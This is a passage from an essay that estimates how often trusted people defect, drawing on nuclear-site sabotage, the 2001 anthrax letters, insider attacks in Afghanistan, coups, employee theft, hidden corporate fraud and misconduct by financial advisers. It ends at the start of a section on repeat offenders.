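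In August 2014, someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine at Doel-4, a Belgian nuclear reactor. The turbine overheated and was severely damaged, and the reactor stayed shut for months. Investigators suspected a worker because the saboteur could get into the turbine hall and knew how to empty the system, but nobody has identified the person responsible. Camp and Williams mention a possible link to Islamic extremists, but the evidence is thin. It consists of video footage of a different Belgian nuclear site, found in a suspected militant's flat.

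The case of Bruce Ivins comes from biology, where one scientist may have sole charge of something lethal. Ivins was a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, killing five people and making at least 17 others ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's care and concluded that he had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the evidence.

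Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the powder without anyone noticing, and many other people had access to spores from the flask. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Bunn and Sagan think he probably did send them, to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in a vaccine he had helped to develop. In *NC3 Insider Threats*, Schouten (2019) also treats him as the likely sender, but adds that nobody has determined his motives. If the FBI was right, the laboratory's screening failed to stop a man whose mental health was deteriorating; otherwise, the sender may well have been another insider, who remains undetected.

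### Why organisations doubt that it could happen to them

Bunn and Sagan found that insiders committed, or helped to commit, every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases the material disappeared without anyone noticing, so insiders probably took that too. This finding doesn't show what share of the staff steal. Fences and guards keep most outsiders away from the material, so nearly all of the few thieves will be insiders.

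A study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. If about 100,000 people worked at such sites, which is a guess, the rate would be one act for every 22,000 person-years, more than 60 times the known rate of espionage among Top Secret clearance holders. Some of the acts may have been accidents, and many saboteurs at nuclear sites seem to have wanted to send management a message rather than release radiation.

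Many managers don't believe that their staff would do such things, and Bunn and Sagan devote much of their guide to this denial. Casinos and diamond mines assume that some employees will steal, but intelligence agencies and nuclear organisations see their staff as a carefully screened elite and often praise their loyalty to keep up morale. Managers can come to believe the praise, and then assume that a background check has dealt with the problem. But many insiders, like Smirnov, gave no sign of trouble until long after they joined.

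Even obvious warnings can go unreported. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants before the authorities in Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. At work, he had called non-Muslim coworkers infidels and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported him, although the rules required it. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 per cent had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand. This figure is of limited use because it leaves out employees who worried someone and then did no harm.

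Security tests can mislead managers too. The company that guarded Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, earned "outstanding" scores in mock attacks and $2.2 million in bonuses. Federal inspectors later found that the company's managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. A clean security record is weak evidence when the organisation that compiles it also profits from it.

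### Why nobody has set off a weapon without orders

As far as anyone knows, no insider has ever caused an unauthorised nuclear explosion. If everyone in the PRP between 1975 and 1990 had been able to set off a weapon alone, this record would be strong evidence of loyalty. With no explosions in 1.65 million person-years, the yearly rate per person would very probably be below 1 in 550,000.

Hardly any of these staff could have started a war, though. Many American weapons had permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with a code from higher up. A crane operator had no means of doing so, and a missile officer needed three others to join in. Even if one officer in a hundred had been willing, and each decided independently, four willing officers would almost never have been on duty together. The clean record on land is therefore compatible with a fair number of staff who would have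 defected if they could.

Submarine crews are a better test of whether people can be trusted, because they had fewer technical barriers to a launch. In 1991 the missiles on American submarines still had no electronic locks, and Abrams concluded that the Navy could not have stopped a determined crew from launching them. Britain had no electronic locks on its nuclear weapons either, and it gave the people who handled them only the usual checks for military service. No crew in either navy launched a missile without orders. But a launch required many people. The US Navy put the minimum at 30, though others thought it was lower. The record therefore shows that no crew ever had enough willing people in the right posts at the same time, but it doesn't show that every crew member was faithful.

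Missile officers also have little temptation to launch without orders. A spy like John Walker could get rich, but an officer who launched a missile without orders would gain nothing and might well get his own family killed. The absence of such launches is mostly evidence that few officers are mad or fanatical, and very little evidence that they would resist a chance to get rich.

Stealing nuclear material can be profitable, and some people have done it. Camp and Williams trace three of their seven cases to the economic collapse after the Soviet Union ended. At Elektrokhimpribor, a Russian nuclear plant, a group that included the director of stable isotope production stole 5 to 10 per cent of an isotope solution and replaced it with distilled water. Other workers excused them, saying there was no other way to make money. Smirnov had worked at his plant for many years, apparently without stealing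 anything, until inflation eroded his wages.

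## Armed partners and bodyguards who attacked the people they served

In 2012, an Afghan soldier who shared a base with foreign troops could kill one of them without special access or an accomplice, because he had a rifle and stood a few metres from the people he was supposed to help.

The foreigners belonged to a coalition led by the United States and NATO, fighting the Taliban, an Islamist insurgent movement. Before it could leave, the coalition had to build an Afghan army and police able to fight without it, so its soldiers trained Afghans, lived beside them and patrolled with them. The Afghans' formal principal was their own government, but it had ordered them to work with the coalition, so an Afghan who deliberately shot his trainer had clearly defected. Soldiers called these shootings green-on-blue attacks, after the colours used for local and coalition forces on military maps.

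### One attack for every 7,400 Afghans in uniform

Ahmad (2017), in *Dress Like Allies, Kill Like Enemies*, compiled these figures from official reports and news stories:

| Year | Afghan forces | Attacks on fellow Afghans | Attacks on coalition | Coalition troops | Coalition deaths in attacks | Share of all coalition deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 125,000 | 8 | 2 | 41,700 | 2 | – |
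| 2008 | 147,910 | 3 | 2 | 51,350 | 2 | 1% |
| 2009 | 191,000 | 7 | 5 | 67,700 | 12 | 2% |
| 2010 | 270,000 | 19 | 5 | 130,930 | 16 | 2.3% |
| 2011 | 323,410 | 20 | 16 | 130,313 | 35 | 6% |
| 2012 | 327,037 | 29 | 44 | 102,508 | 62 | 15% |
| 2013 | 338,153 | 33 | 13 | 84,271 | 14 | 9.9% |
| 2014 | 350,000 | 27 | 7 | 28,360 | 4 | 5.3% |
| 2015 | 352,000 | 69 | 5 | 12,905 | 8 | 14.8% |
| 2016 | 352,000 | 56 | 3 | 13,332 | 2 | 12.5% |

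In the worst year, the rate was:

44 ÷ 327,037 = 0.000135 per person per year

That is about one attack for every 7,400 Afghans in uniform. Over the ten years, the rate was one attack per 27,000 person-years, roughly 110 times the known rate of espionage among Americans with security clearances. But the two groups faced very different conditions. The Afghan forces more than doubled in five years and recruited during a civil war, and the Taliban sometimes pressured soldiers by kidnapping their relatives.

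Counting attackers instead of attacks raises the rate. *Murder on Maneuver* (Shortland, Nader and colleagues, 2018) identified 153 attackers in 112 attacks between 2007 and 2013. At that ratio, about 60 people took part in the 2012 attacks, or one in 5,400. But some of these attackers shouldn't count, because they were Taliban fighters wearing uniforms from a market stall, and nobody had entrusted them with anything.

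A shooting is much harder to hide than spying, so probably only a small share of fatal attacks stayed hidden. The share is larger for attacks that hurt nobody. According to Long War Journal's *Green-on-blue attacks in Afghanistan* (2012), the coalition generally didn't announce those and kept the total number secret. In 2013 the Pentagon reclassified 11 older incidents as insider attacks, and it counts 48 attacks for 2012 instead of 44.

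Afghans in uniform attacked one another more often than they attacked foreigners. Including those attacks raises the ten-year rate to one per 7,400 person-years.

### Why so few attackers did so much damage

At the 2012 rate, a trainer who worked with 100 Afghans for a year had about a 1.3 per cent chance that one of them would attack. For a team advising a battalion of 600, the chance was nearly 8 per cent, and the coalition had many teams. The attackers usually fired on unsuspecting people at close range, so a few attacks could kill many soldiers. *Green on Blue Attacks Are Only a Small Part of the Problem*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes 15 of the coalition's 53 deaths in August 2012 to such attacks.

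The trainers could not tell which Afghan was the one in 7,400, so they had to guard against all of them. Commanders told their troops to carry loaded weapons even inside their bases. After the attacks surged that summer, the US military temporarily suspended joint patrols, as The Independent's *US military blames many Afghan insider attacks on personal causes* reports. These precautions hindered the training that the coalition's departure depended on. They also risked creating new grievances, since Afghan soldiers already resented having to hand over their weapons at the gates of shared bases.

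The Taliban gained from an attack whether or not they had arranged it, and they often claimed attacks they had no part in. General John Allen, who commanded the coalition, said his troops would sacrifice a lot for the campaign but were "not willing to be murdered for it". Ahmad thinks the attacks may have contributed to the record low in American support for the war in mid-2013. That is plausible, but by then the war had lasted nearly twelve years, and Americans had many other reasons to be tired of it.

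### Infiltrators, recruits and soldiers with grievances

Some attackers were Taliban fighters who had enlisted in order to kill, some were serving soldiers whom the Taliban had recruited or blackmailed, and some acted alone. In October 2012 an employee of the Afghan intelligence service blew himself up in Kandahar province, killing two Americans and four Afghans. He had worked for the service for eight years, and a week before the attack he moved his wife and children to Pakistan. A year later, near Kabul, an Afghan soldier opened fire after coalition troops tried to take a laptop from him, and the Taliban denied any involvement.

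Officials disagreed about how common each kind was, and sometimes contradicted themselves. Long War Journal records that NATO commanders at first blamed 90 per cent of attacks on cultural differences and personal enmity. In May 2012 Allen said Taliban infiltrators were behind about half. By August his estimate was a quarter, and it now included men the Taliban had coerced. The Afghan government blamed foreign spies, by which it mostly meant Pakistan.

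The coalition reviewed the 79 attacks up to September 2012 and attributed 30 to personal motives, 11 to Taliban recruitment of serving men and only 5 to infiltration. It could not determine the motive for the other 33. A few months later it revised this view, finding that about half of the 2012 attacks had some link to insurgents, although in a third of those the attacker had contacted them only after the attack, perhaps because he needed somewhere to hide. It could not trace any of that year's attacks to a personal insult.

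Researchers also differed on the causes. Jeffrey Bordin, a behavioural scientist working for the US Army, held group discussions in 2011 with Afghan soldiers, who complained of night raids, civilian deaths, searches of women's rooms and Americans who swore at them. Bordin concluded that this kind of friction was behind many killings. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist who interviewed attackers in prison, disagreed. Shortland and colleagues report that he studied 49 attacks and found that none began with a personal confrontation and that insurgents had recruited only 7 of the attackers. Most had shot strangers out of anger at what foreigners as a group had done. Shortland and colleagues also cite a report by the Centre for Conflict and Peace Studies, in which jailed attackers pointed to an American pastor who burned Qurans and a US sergeant who murdered 16 villagers.

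Sageman's evidence seems better, because he asked people who had attacked someone. Bordin's discussions show that resentment was common, but almost no one who felt it carried out an attack. However, Sageman could interview only the attackers who had survived, and they may differ from those who died.

Shortland and colleagues tested one version of the collective explanation by comparing attacks with civilian casualties caused by coalition forces, by month and region. After controlling for troop numbers and regional differences, they found no significant relationship. This counts against the idea that attackers were avenging recent local casualties, but a soldier could also be angry about an event a year earlier or in another country.

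In 2012 about 99.98 per cent of Afghans in uniform did not attack the coalition, although many disliked it and most had easy access to weapons. Not all of this restraint is evidence of loyalty. About four in ten of the attackers in Long War Journal's records were killed, so even a soldier who hated his trainers had a strong reason not to attack them.

### Vetting, armed guards and distance

After the surge in attacks, the Afghan government adopted an eight-step check for recruits, which included letters from local elders, a criminal record check, drug tests and biometric data. Commanders removed hundreds of soldiers they suspected, and searched for Taliban songs on the phones of men returning from leave. Coalition units appointed "guardian angels", armed soldiers assigned to protect colleagues working with Afghans. Trainers removed the bolts from recruits' rifles or had recruits practise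 with wooden rifles. Both sides also gave lessons in manners, which taught Americans not to ask Afghans about their wives and Afghans not to take offence if Americans did.

The new checks had obvious weaknesses, as Ahmad points out. Identity cards could be forged, elders could be intimidated and screeners could be bribed.

In 2013 the number of attacks fell to 13. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report confirms high toll from Afghan insider attacks in 2012* attributes the drop to better vetting, fewer American soldiers and more controlled training. Troop withdrawals can't have been the main cause that year, because coalition numbers fell by only 18 per cent while attacks fell by 70 per cent.

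After 2013, the number of attacks fell almost entirely because there were fewer coalition troops. Long War Journal counts fewer attacks than Ahmad in the later years, and its figures give about 15 attacks per 100,000 coalition troops in 2013 and in each of the next three years. On Ahmad's figures the rate rose again, reaching 39 in 2015, close to the 43 of 2012. The 2015 rate is based on only five attacks, and most of the remaining troops were there to train and advise Afghans, so they may have had more contact with them than the average soldier did in 2012. But neither count is evidence that an individual coalition soldier became safer from his Afghan partners after 2013.

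In 2013, attacks on the coalition fell by 70 per cent, while attacks on fellow Afghans rose from 29 to 33, and by 2015 there were 69. Better vetting should protect Afghans and foreigners alike, because it keeps dangerous recruits from getting weapons. Guardian angels and separate patrols protect only the foreigners. Fewer and better guarded contacts between the two forces therefore probably explain most of the drop in attacks on the coalition.

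Shortland and colleagues provide some further support for this. They found that each doubling of coalition troops in a region multiplied the odds of at least one attack there in a given month by 5.4. But they warn that troop numbers don't fully measure contact, because the rules introduced in 2012 kept Afghans and foreigners apart while many foreign troops were still in the country.

The case against vetting is not conclusive. Afghan forces were taking over the fighting, which gave the Taliban more reason to attack them from within, and without the new checks those forces might have suffered even more such attacks. By March 2013, counterintelligence teams had dealt with 94 people whom they considered threats. If a fifth of those people would have gone on to attack coalition troops, stopping them would account for more than half of the drop, but nobody knows how many would have.

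### The guards who killed Indira Gandhi

In June 1984 Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India, sent the army into the Golden Temple in Amritsar, Sikhism's holiest shrine, to remove armed militants. Many people died, and Gandhi and her family received death threats. Her security staff brought in more guards. Someone also suggested that Sikh bodyguards serve only on the outer perimeter of her compound, but Gandhi objected, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan 2018).

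In Stanford CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel discussion, the political scientist Scott Sagan recounts why Indira Gandhi kept Sikh bodyguards. She said that India was a democracy of many religions, and that her favourite guard, Beant Singh, was a Sikh and loyal to her. On 31 October 1984, he and another Sikh guard, Satwant Singh, shot her dead at her home. Sagan says they had conspired to be on duty together. Conspirators can defeat the two-person rule for nuclear weapons in the same way.

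Gandhi may well have been right about Beant Singh's past. Bunn and Sagan describe him as a loyal guard for years, until a few weeks before the killing. During those years he could be faithful to both the prime minister and his religion. His good record was real evidence of loyalty, but it was of little use in predicting which he would choose once the attack on the temple forced him to choose between them.

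Moving all the Sikh guards to the perimeter might have saved Gandhi's life. It would also have treated them all as suspects because of what two of them would do, and helped the militants, who wanted Sikhs to believe that India had no place for them. Her refusal was a reasonable political decision, but it left her relying on her own judgement of a man whose loyalties had changed.

Such a change can be slow and visible. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at the Fort Hood base in Texas in 2009. The political scientist Amy Zegart said in the same Stanford CISAC discussion that Hasan had grown more radical over six years, in full view of his colleagues. He emailed an al-Qaeda cleric to ask whether a Muslim soldier who killed his comrades would be a martyr. The investigator spent four hours on the case and decided that the emails were research.

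### Armies that overthrew their rulers

Indira Gandhi's killers could expect little except death or prison, but guards who act together can sometimes expect a reward. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, killed the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

Modern armies have also often tried to overthrow the governments they served. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempts by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove a government illegally. In 227 of them, the plotters held power for at least a week. If there were on average 140 independent countries in those 61 years, which is a rough guess, a government faced an attempt about once every 19 years and lost power to one about once every 38. These averages hide large differences, since some countries had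 many coups and others had none.

These are rates per government, so they can't be compared directly with the rate per Afghan soldier. A country may have 50,000 soldiers, nearly all of whom never plot against anyone, and still lose its president to a few of them. But the rates do show that people with the means to seize a country, which the faithful bookkeeper and clerk never had, try it fairly often, and that about half of those who try succeed.

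A rate per soldier would also be hard to interpret. Many of the troops in a coup are following their officers' orders, and some may not know what the orders are for. A private who occupies the television station on his colonel's orders is being loyal to the colonel, and the colonel's defection succeeds because of that loyalty.

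## Employees who handle an employer's money

Many more people are in a position to steal from their employer than to seize a country. They write cheques, approve invoices, order stock or work at a till, and their employer can't check every transaction. Their temptation is also more ordinary than a spy's or an assassin's, since almost anyone could use more money. The evidence about these employees comes from investigated frauds, anonymous confessions and an accident that exposed hidden fraud in big companies.

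### 2,402 investigated frauds

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys examiners about cases in which people defrauded their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, but some very large frauds raised the average to $1,457,000. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

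Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits did, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Coworkers seem more useful for detection here than among clearance holders, who very rarely report each other. But these figures don't show how many coworkers noticed a fraud and kept quiet.

Losses rose with the offender's seniority and length of service:

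| Offender | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 |
| Under 1 year of service | 10% | $50,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| Over 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |

Among those who stole, owners and executives took about three times as much per month as ordinary employees and continued for about three times as long (23 months compared with 8). They can often overrule the people who would normally check their work. Employers also punished them less severely, dismissing 52 per cent of them compared with 75 per cent of ordinary employees, and leaving 12 per cent unpunished compared with 2 per cent.

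A fifth of the offenders had more than ten years of service, so a long clean record doesn't guarantee honesty. It may still be a good sign, but the study can't show whether it is, because it has no data on how many long-serving employees stayed honest.

Many firms require two people to approve a payment, on the same principle as the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In 49 per cent of ACFE's cases, the offender had at least one accomplice, who might be a colleague, a supplier or a customer. The median loss was $55,000 when the offender acted alone and $324,000 when three or more people worked together. These figures suggest that the nuclear experts who dismissed the danger of several insiders working together may have underestimated it.

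### Why most offenders had passed their background checks

Employers had run background checks on 64 per cent of the fraudsters in the study, and 88 per cent of those checks showed no red flag. So about 56 per cent of all the fraudsters had passed a check, 36 per cent had never had one, and 8 per cent had shown a red flag and got the job anyway. The 88 per cent figure is the study's best-known finding, but Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026) applies it to all the fraudsters rather than only those who were checked.

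The share of offenders who had clean background checks does not show how well the checks work, because the sample contains only people whom an employer hired and leaves out anyone rejected because of a check. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, and 20 of them would steal. If a check identifies 15 of the 20, the employer rejects those 15, and the other five get jobs and steal. If the check identifies none of them, all 20 get jobs and steal. Every thief had a clean check in both cases, even though the check in the first case stopped three quarters of the would-be thieves.

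The study does show that criminal record checks are limited, because most offenders have no record to find. Only 4 per cent had a previous fraud conviction. Employers often deal with fraud privately, and they referred 54 per cent of these cases to law enforcement, down from 69 per cent in 2008. Half of those who didn't refer a case thought internal discipline was enough, and about a third feared bad publicity. Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, told Security Management that unreported fraudsters become "some other organization's problem" because they are free to look for new jobs with no paper trail.

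Small firms report theft even less often. University of Cincinnati's *Surprising Survey* (2014) found that only 16 per cent of small businesses that suffered employee theft told the police. Some owners thought the theft too minor to do more than fire the thief, and lawyers often advised others that prosecution would cost more than it was worth. If we assume, for illustration, that owners notice half of all thefts and report 16 per cent of those, police records contain only 8 per cent of the total.

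### Why these cases don't give a defection rate

ACFE's 2,402 fraud cases don't include a count of employees who weren't involved in fraud. ACFE asked each examiner for the single largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so the cases aren't a random sample. Nearly three in ten examiners had handled more than 20 cases in two years, so they left out many smaller ones. The true median loss from employee fraud is therefore almost certainly well below $104,000.

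News stories about the study often repeat its estimate that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud each year. The estimate is based on fraud examiners' opinions, not measurement. ACFE applies the percentage to gross world product, about $111 trillion in 2024, and gets a loss of more than $5.5 trillion. But gross world product is smaller than the world's total revenue because it leaves out most of what firms pay each other for supplies.

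The 5 per cent estimate also looks high when applied to a single firm. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees and $200 million in revenue would lose $10 million a year. That would take about seven new frauds every year, each of average size for a sample already skewed toward large frauds. Some firms are that corrupt, but it is hard to believe that the typical firm is. Fraud investigators may well overestimate how common fraud is because they see so much of it.

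### What employees admit anonymously

Anonymous surveys avoid the missing denominator by asking honest and dishonest employees alike. The classic example is Clark and Hollinger (1981), in *Theft by Employees in Work Organizations*. These two sociologists approached 16 retail chains, 21 hospitals and 10 electronics manufacturers in three American metropolitan areas, and sent questionnaires to a random sample of staff at every level. In all, 9,175 employees replied and reported what they had done in the past year. An executive summary that the National Institute of Justice published in 1983 gives the answers for each act, including these:

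| Act in the past year | Industry | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Misused the staff discount | Retail | 28.9% |
| Took hospital supplies | Hospitals | 27.3% |
| Took raw materials | Manufacturing | 14.3% |
| Took tools or equipment | Manufacturing | 8.7% |
| Took or used patients' medication | Hospitals | 7.8% |
| Took merchandise | Retail | 6.6% |
| Deliberately undercharged for a purchase | Retail | 3.2% |
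| Took or borrowed money without approval | Retail | 2.7% |
| Took precious metals | Manufacturing | 1.8% |

In each industry, between 28 and 35 per cent of employees admitted at least one of the acts on the researchers' list. Most of what they admitted was petty. A nurse who takes bandages home has defected only if she knows her employer objects, and many employers seemed not to care. In an earlier survey that Clark and Hollinger cite, 41 of the 49 shop workers who admitted taking things said they felt no guilt.

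The more serious acts were less common. About 1 in 37 retail employees had taken or "borrowed" money, most of them no more than three times. Only about 1 in 500 did it at least weekly. But 1 in 13 hospital employees had taken or used medication intended for patients, which is much harder to excuse than taking bandages.

These figures are probably too low. About 46 per cent of the people in the sample didn't reply, and those who had stolen had more reason not to. Some of the people who didn't reply had left their jobs, and the researchers put the response rate at 65 to 70 per cent after allowing for them. Some thieves surely lied, even anonymously. The retail sample also included people who never handled cash, so the rate among those who did may have been higher. In all three industries, theft was most common in jobs with the freest access to things worth taking, such as sales clerk, engineer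 and nurse.

The best predictor of theft was how likely employees thought they were to be caught, and those who saw a high risk stole less. This supports the pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue, who suspects that people behave well because they imagine being discovered. But the causation could partly run the other way, since someone who steals for a year without being caught learns that the risk is low. Also, about two thirds of employees admitted no theft, and it is hard to believe that they all expected to be caught if they took something as minor as a box of pens.

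Employee theft depended more on the workplace than on the city. Police recorded almost twice as much larceny per person in Dallas-Fort Worth as in Cleveland, yet employees in the two areas reported similar amounts of theft. Within retail, theft was four times as common in some companies as in others. One manufacturer went through a troubled takeover during the study, and its employees told interviewers that theft had increased greatly. If the same people steal more after a troubled takeover, their honesty depends partly on how their employer treats them.

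Theft was also lower at companies that checked applicants' job histories. This finding is more useful for judging background checks than ACFE's 88 per cent, because it compares companies that screen with companies that don't. But it is only a correlation, and companies that screen carefully may also take other precautions against theft, such as locking their stockrooms.

Later surveys are less informative. More than 30 years after the original study, Hollinger wrote in a column that people took office supplies just as often as before, based on a repeated survey by a private firm, Kessler. HCAMag's *Two in three employees admit to workplace 'theft'* describes a poll of 1,000 American workers by the website Business.com, in which 67 per cent admitted to some kind of theft, with naps included in the definition. Clark and Hollinger had counted long lunches, false sick days and slow work separately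 from theft, and 65 to 82 per cent of employees, depending on the industry, admitted to something of that kind. The poll's 67 per cent is therefore no evidence that employees have become more dishonest.

### How an auditor's collapse exposed hidden fraud

Surveys depend on people's willingness to confess, and executives who confess to falsifying a company's accounts risk prison. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) uses another method to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Executives run a listed company for the shareholders who own it, so an executive who deceives the shareholders has defected. An outside auditor checks the accounts. In late 2001 a scandal destroyed the energy company Enron, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon afterwards.

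Andersen had audited roughly a fifth of America's large listed companies. When it collapsed, they all suddenly needed new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old frauds because they might be blamed for any they missed. Regulators, investors and journalists were suspicious of these companies too. The executives could not have foreseen this, so it couldn't have affected whether they committed fraud in the years before. The collapse was therefore a natural experiment in which one group of companies was inspected much more thoroughly than the rest, for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

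The calculation needs two assumptions. One is that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, and d the share of frauds that come to light in normal times. Then:

known fraud at other companies = f × d

known fraud at former Andersen clients = f × 1

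Dividing the first line by the second removes f and leaves d, so we can work out what share of fraud normally comes to light without knowing how much fraud there was.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* quotes Dyck saying that they found three times as much detected fraud at the former Andersen clients. So d is about one third, and the hidden share is about two thirds. This hidden share is within the range that seemed reasonable for spies, a half to nine tenths, although there is no strong reason to expect the two to match.

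In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the detection share gives the total:

3.4% ÷ 0.33 = about 10%

One large company in ten was therefore deceiving its investors at any given time, though allowing for chance the figure could be from 7 to 14 per cent. The estimate has also changed as the researchers revised their work. In 2014 they thought that a quarter of frauds came to light and that one company in seven was committing fraud. The later version of *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (2021) estimates that a third of frauds came to light and that 11 per cent of companies were committing fraud.

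The share of fraud that is detected depends on what counts as fraud. It was 29 per cent for frauds that auditors uncovered, 34 per cent for corrections to published accounts, 47 per cent for shareholder lawsuits and 52 per cent for enforcement actions by the US financial regulator. The researchers sensibly based their figure of one third on the first two measures, because a new auditor is most likely to find that kind of fraud, but they then applied it to the lawsuits. With the lawsuits' own detection share, the total would be about 7 per cent.

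The extra scrutiny surely missed some frauds, so the true total is higher than the estimate, which the researchers call a lower bound. If the scrutiny found only 80 per cent of frauds, the detection share would fall to 26 per cent and the total would rise to 13 per cent.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies is more troubling, because an error there could push the estimate the other way. If fraud had been twice as common among them, two thirds of frauds would normally come to light, and only about 5 per cent of other companies would have been committing fraud. The researchers found no more known fraud among Andersen's clients before 2001 than elsewhere. But a lax auditor attracts cheats and also fails to catch them, so known fraud could look normal while hidden fraud was high. A better check used statistical warning signs in the companies' accounts, which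 can point to undiscovered manipulation. Andersen's clients looked no more suspicious by this measure, so the assumption is plausible, though the warning signs are far from perfect.

Another problem is that the companies nearly always settled the lawsuits without a court deciding whether anyone had meant to deceive. Some of the alleged frauds were probably honest mistakes. The University of Toronto notes that earlier research put the share of companies involved in fraud at 10 to 18 per cent, so the estimate is at least not an outlier.

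### From stolen bandages to false accounts

The estimate of 10 per cent is a share of companies, and most people at a fraudulent company have nothing to do with the fraud. To get a rate per person, suppose that each company has five executives who could falsify the accounts, that one executive is responsible for each fraud, and that a fraud lasts two years, the median for false financial statements in ACFE's cases. About 5 per cent of companies would then start a fraud each year, and so would 1 executive in 100. The number of executives and the single culprit are guesses, so the real rate could easily be a few times higher or lower.

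| Act | People at risk | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any theft or misuse on the survey's list | Employees in three industries | About 1 in 3 |
| Taking or using patients' medication | Hospital employees | 1 in 13 |
| Taking merchandise | Retail employees | 1 in 15 |
| Taking or borrowing money | Retail employees | 1 in 37 |
| Taking or borrowing money at least weekly | Retail employees | About 1 in 500 |
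| Starting a securities fraud | Senior executives of large companies | Perhaps 1 in 100 |

Among ordinary employees, petty theft is more than 100 times as common as regularly taking cash. None of these sources gives a rate for stealing $100,000, the typical loss in ACFE's sample, but it must be lower still. Executives are an exception. They seem to commit fraud more often than shop workers regularly take cash, even though their frauds can cost investors a fortune. Executives have more to gain, and fewer people can stop them.

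All of these rates are far higher than the rate of espionage by clearance holders, which is one known case per three million years of service. Part of the gap exists because the survey includes thefts that no employer discovered. But even if the authorities knew of only one spy in a hundred, taking money from a shop would still be about 800 times as common as spying.

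## Financial advisers and guardians whose clients cannot check them

A retired teacher hires an adviser to invest her savings because she doesn't understand investments. If the fund he picks does badly, she can't easily tell whether he was unlucky or careless, or chose it for the commission. People with advanced dementia are in a worse position, since they may never learn that a relative has emptied their account. Someone who relies on an AI that knows far more than they do is in much the same position as the teacher.

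### A register of 1.2 million financial advisers

American stockbrokers, many of whom now call themselves financial advisers, must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the industry under authority from Congress. FINRA's public database, BrokerCheck, lists each adviser's past employers and "disclosures", records of events such as customer complaints, penalties, criminal cases and bankruptcies. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used BrokerCheck to follow everyone registered between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people over a total of roughly 8 million person-years.

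FINRA sorts disclosures into 23 categories, and the three economists counted six of them as misconduct. These cover complaints that ended in a settlement or an award to the customer, final rulings against the adviser in regulatory, criminal and civil cases, and job losses after allegations of wrongdoing. They excluded bankruptcies and complaints that were pending, withdrawn or unsuccessful.

By this definition, 0.60 per cent of advisers, or 1 in 167, had new misconduct on their record in an average year. Over their whole careers, 7.28 per cent had at least one case. The median settlement was $40,000, more than half the net worth of the median American household in 2011. The yearly misconduct rate is at least 60 times the recorded rate of corruption among American public employees, though a customer can win a settlement with much less evidence than a prosecutor needs.

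BrokerCheck lists every registered adviser, including the great majority with no misconduct on record, so we can use it to calculate a rate of misconduct, which we can't do with ACFE's file of frauds. An adviser's record also stays with them when they change firms.

### What the register misses

BrokerCheck contains only misconduct that someone noticed and reported, and confused clients surely overlook a lot. Arbitrators decide many of the disputes, and critics accuse them of favouring the industry. The register also includes people who never deal with clients, so the rate among those who do must be higher than 0.60 per cent. The fall of Arthur Andersen suggested that two thirds of company frauds go undetected. If the same were true of advisers' misconduct, the true rate would be 1 in 56.

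Other harmful conduct is legal. In the American Economic Association interview *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024), Egan explains that brokers don't have the same duty as investment advisers to look out for a client's best financial interests. A broker who knowingly recommends the worse of two funds because it pays him more may not have broken any rule, but he has still defected, because he used the client's trust against her interests. But a stricter duty may not be enough to prevent misconduct. Advisers who had passed the exam for investment advisers were about 50 per cent more likely than average to commit new misconduct, perhaps because they deal with ordinary savers more often.

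BrokerCheck also includes cases that weren't defection. A firm may settle a weak complaint to save legal costs, and an adviser may recommend an unsuitable investment because he doesn't understand it either. Egan and colleagues analysed the text of 116,826 disclosures about customer and regulatory disputes. A quarter involved unsuitable investments, a third involved misrepresentation or the omission of key facts, and about 7 per cent involved fraud. If the same proportions held for all misconduct, the yearly rate would be about 1 in 2,400 advisers for fraud alone, and about 1 in 400 with misrepresentation and omissions included. FINRA suspended or barred roughly 700 advisers in 2015, or 1 in 920, which lies between the two. The rate of known, deliberate misconduct is therefore probably several times lower than the headline figure.

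### Repeat offenders and the firms that hire them

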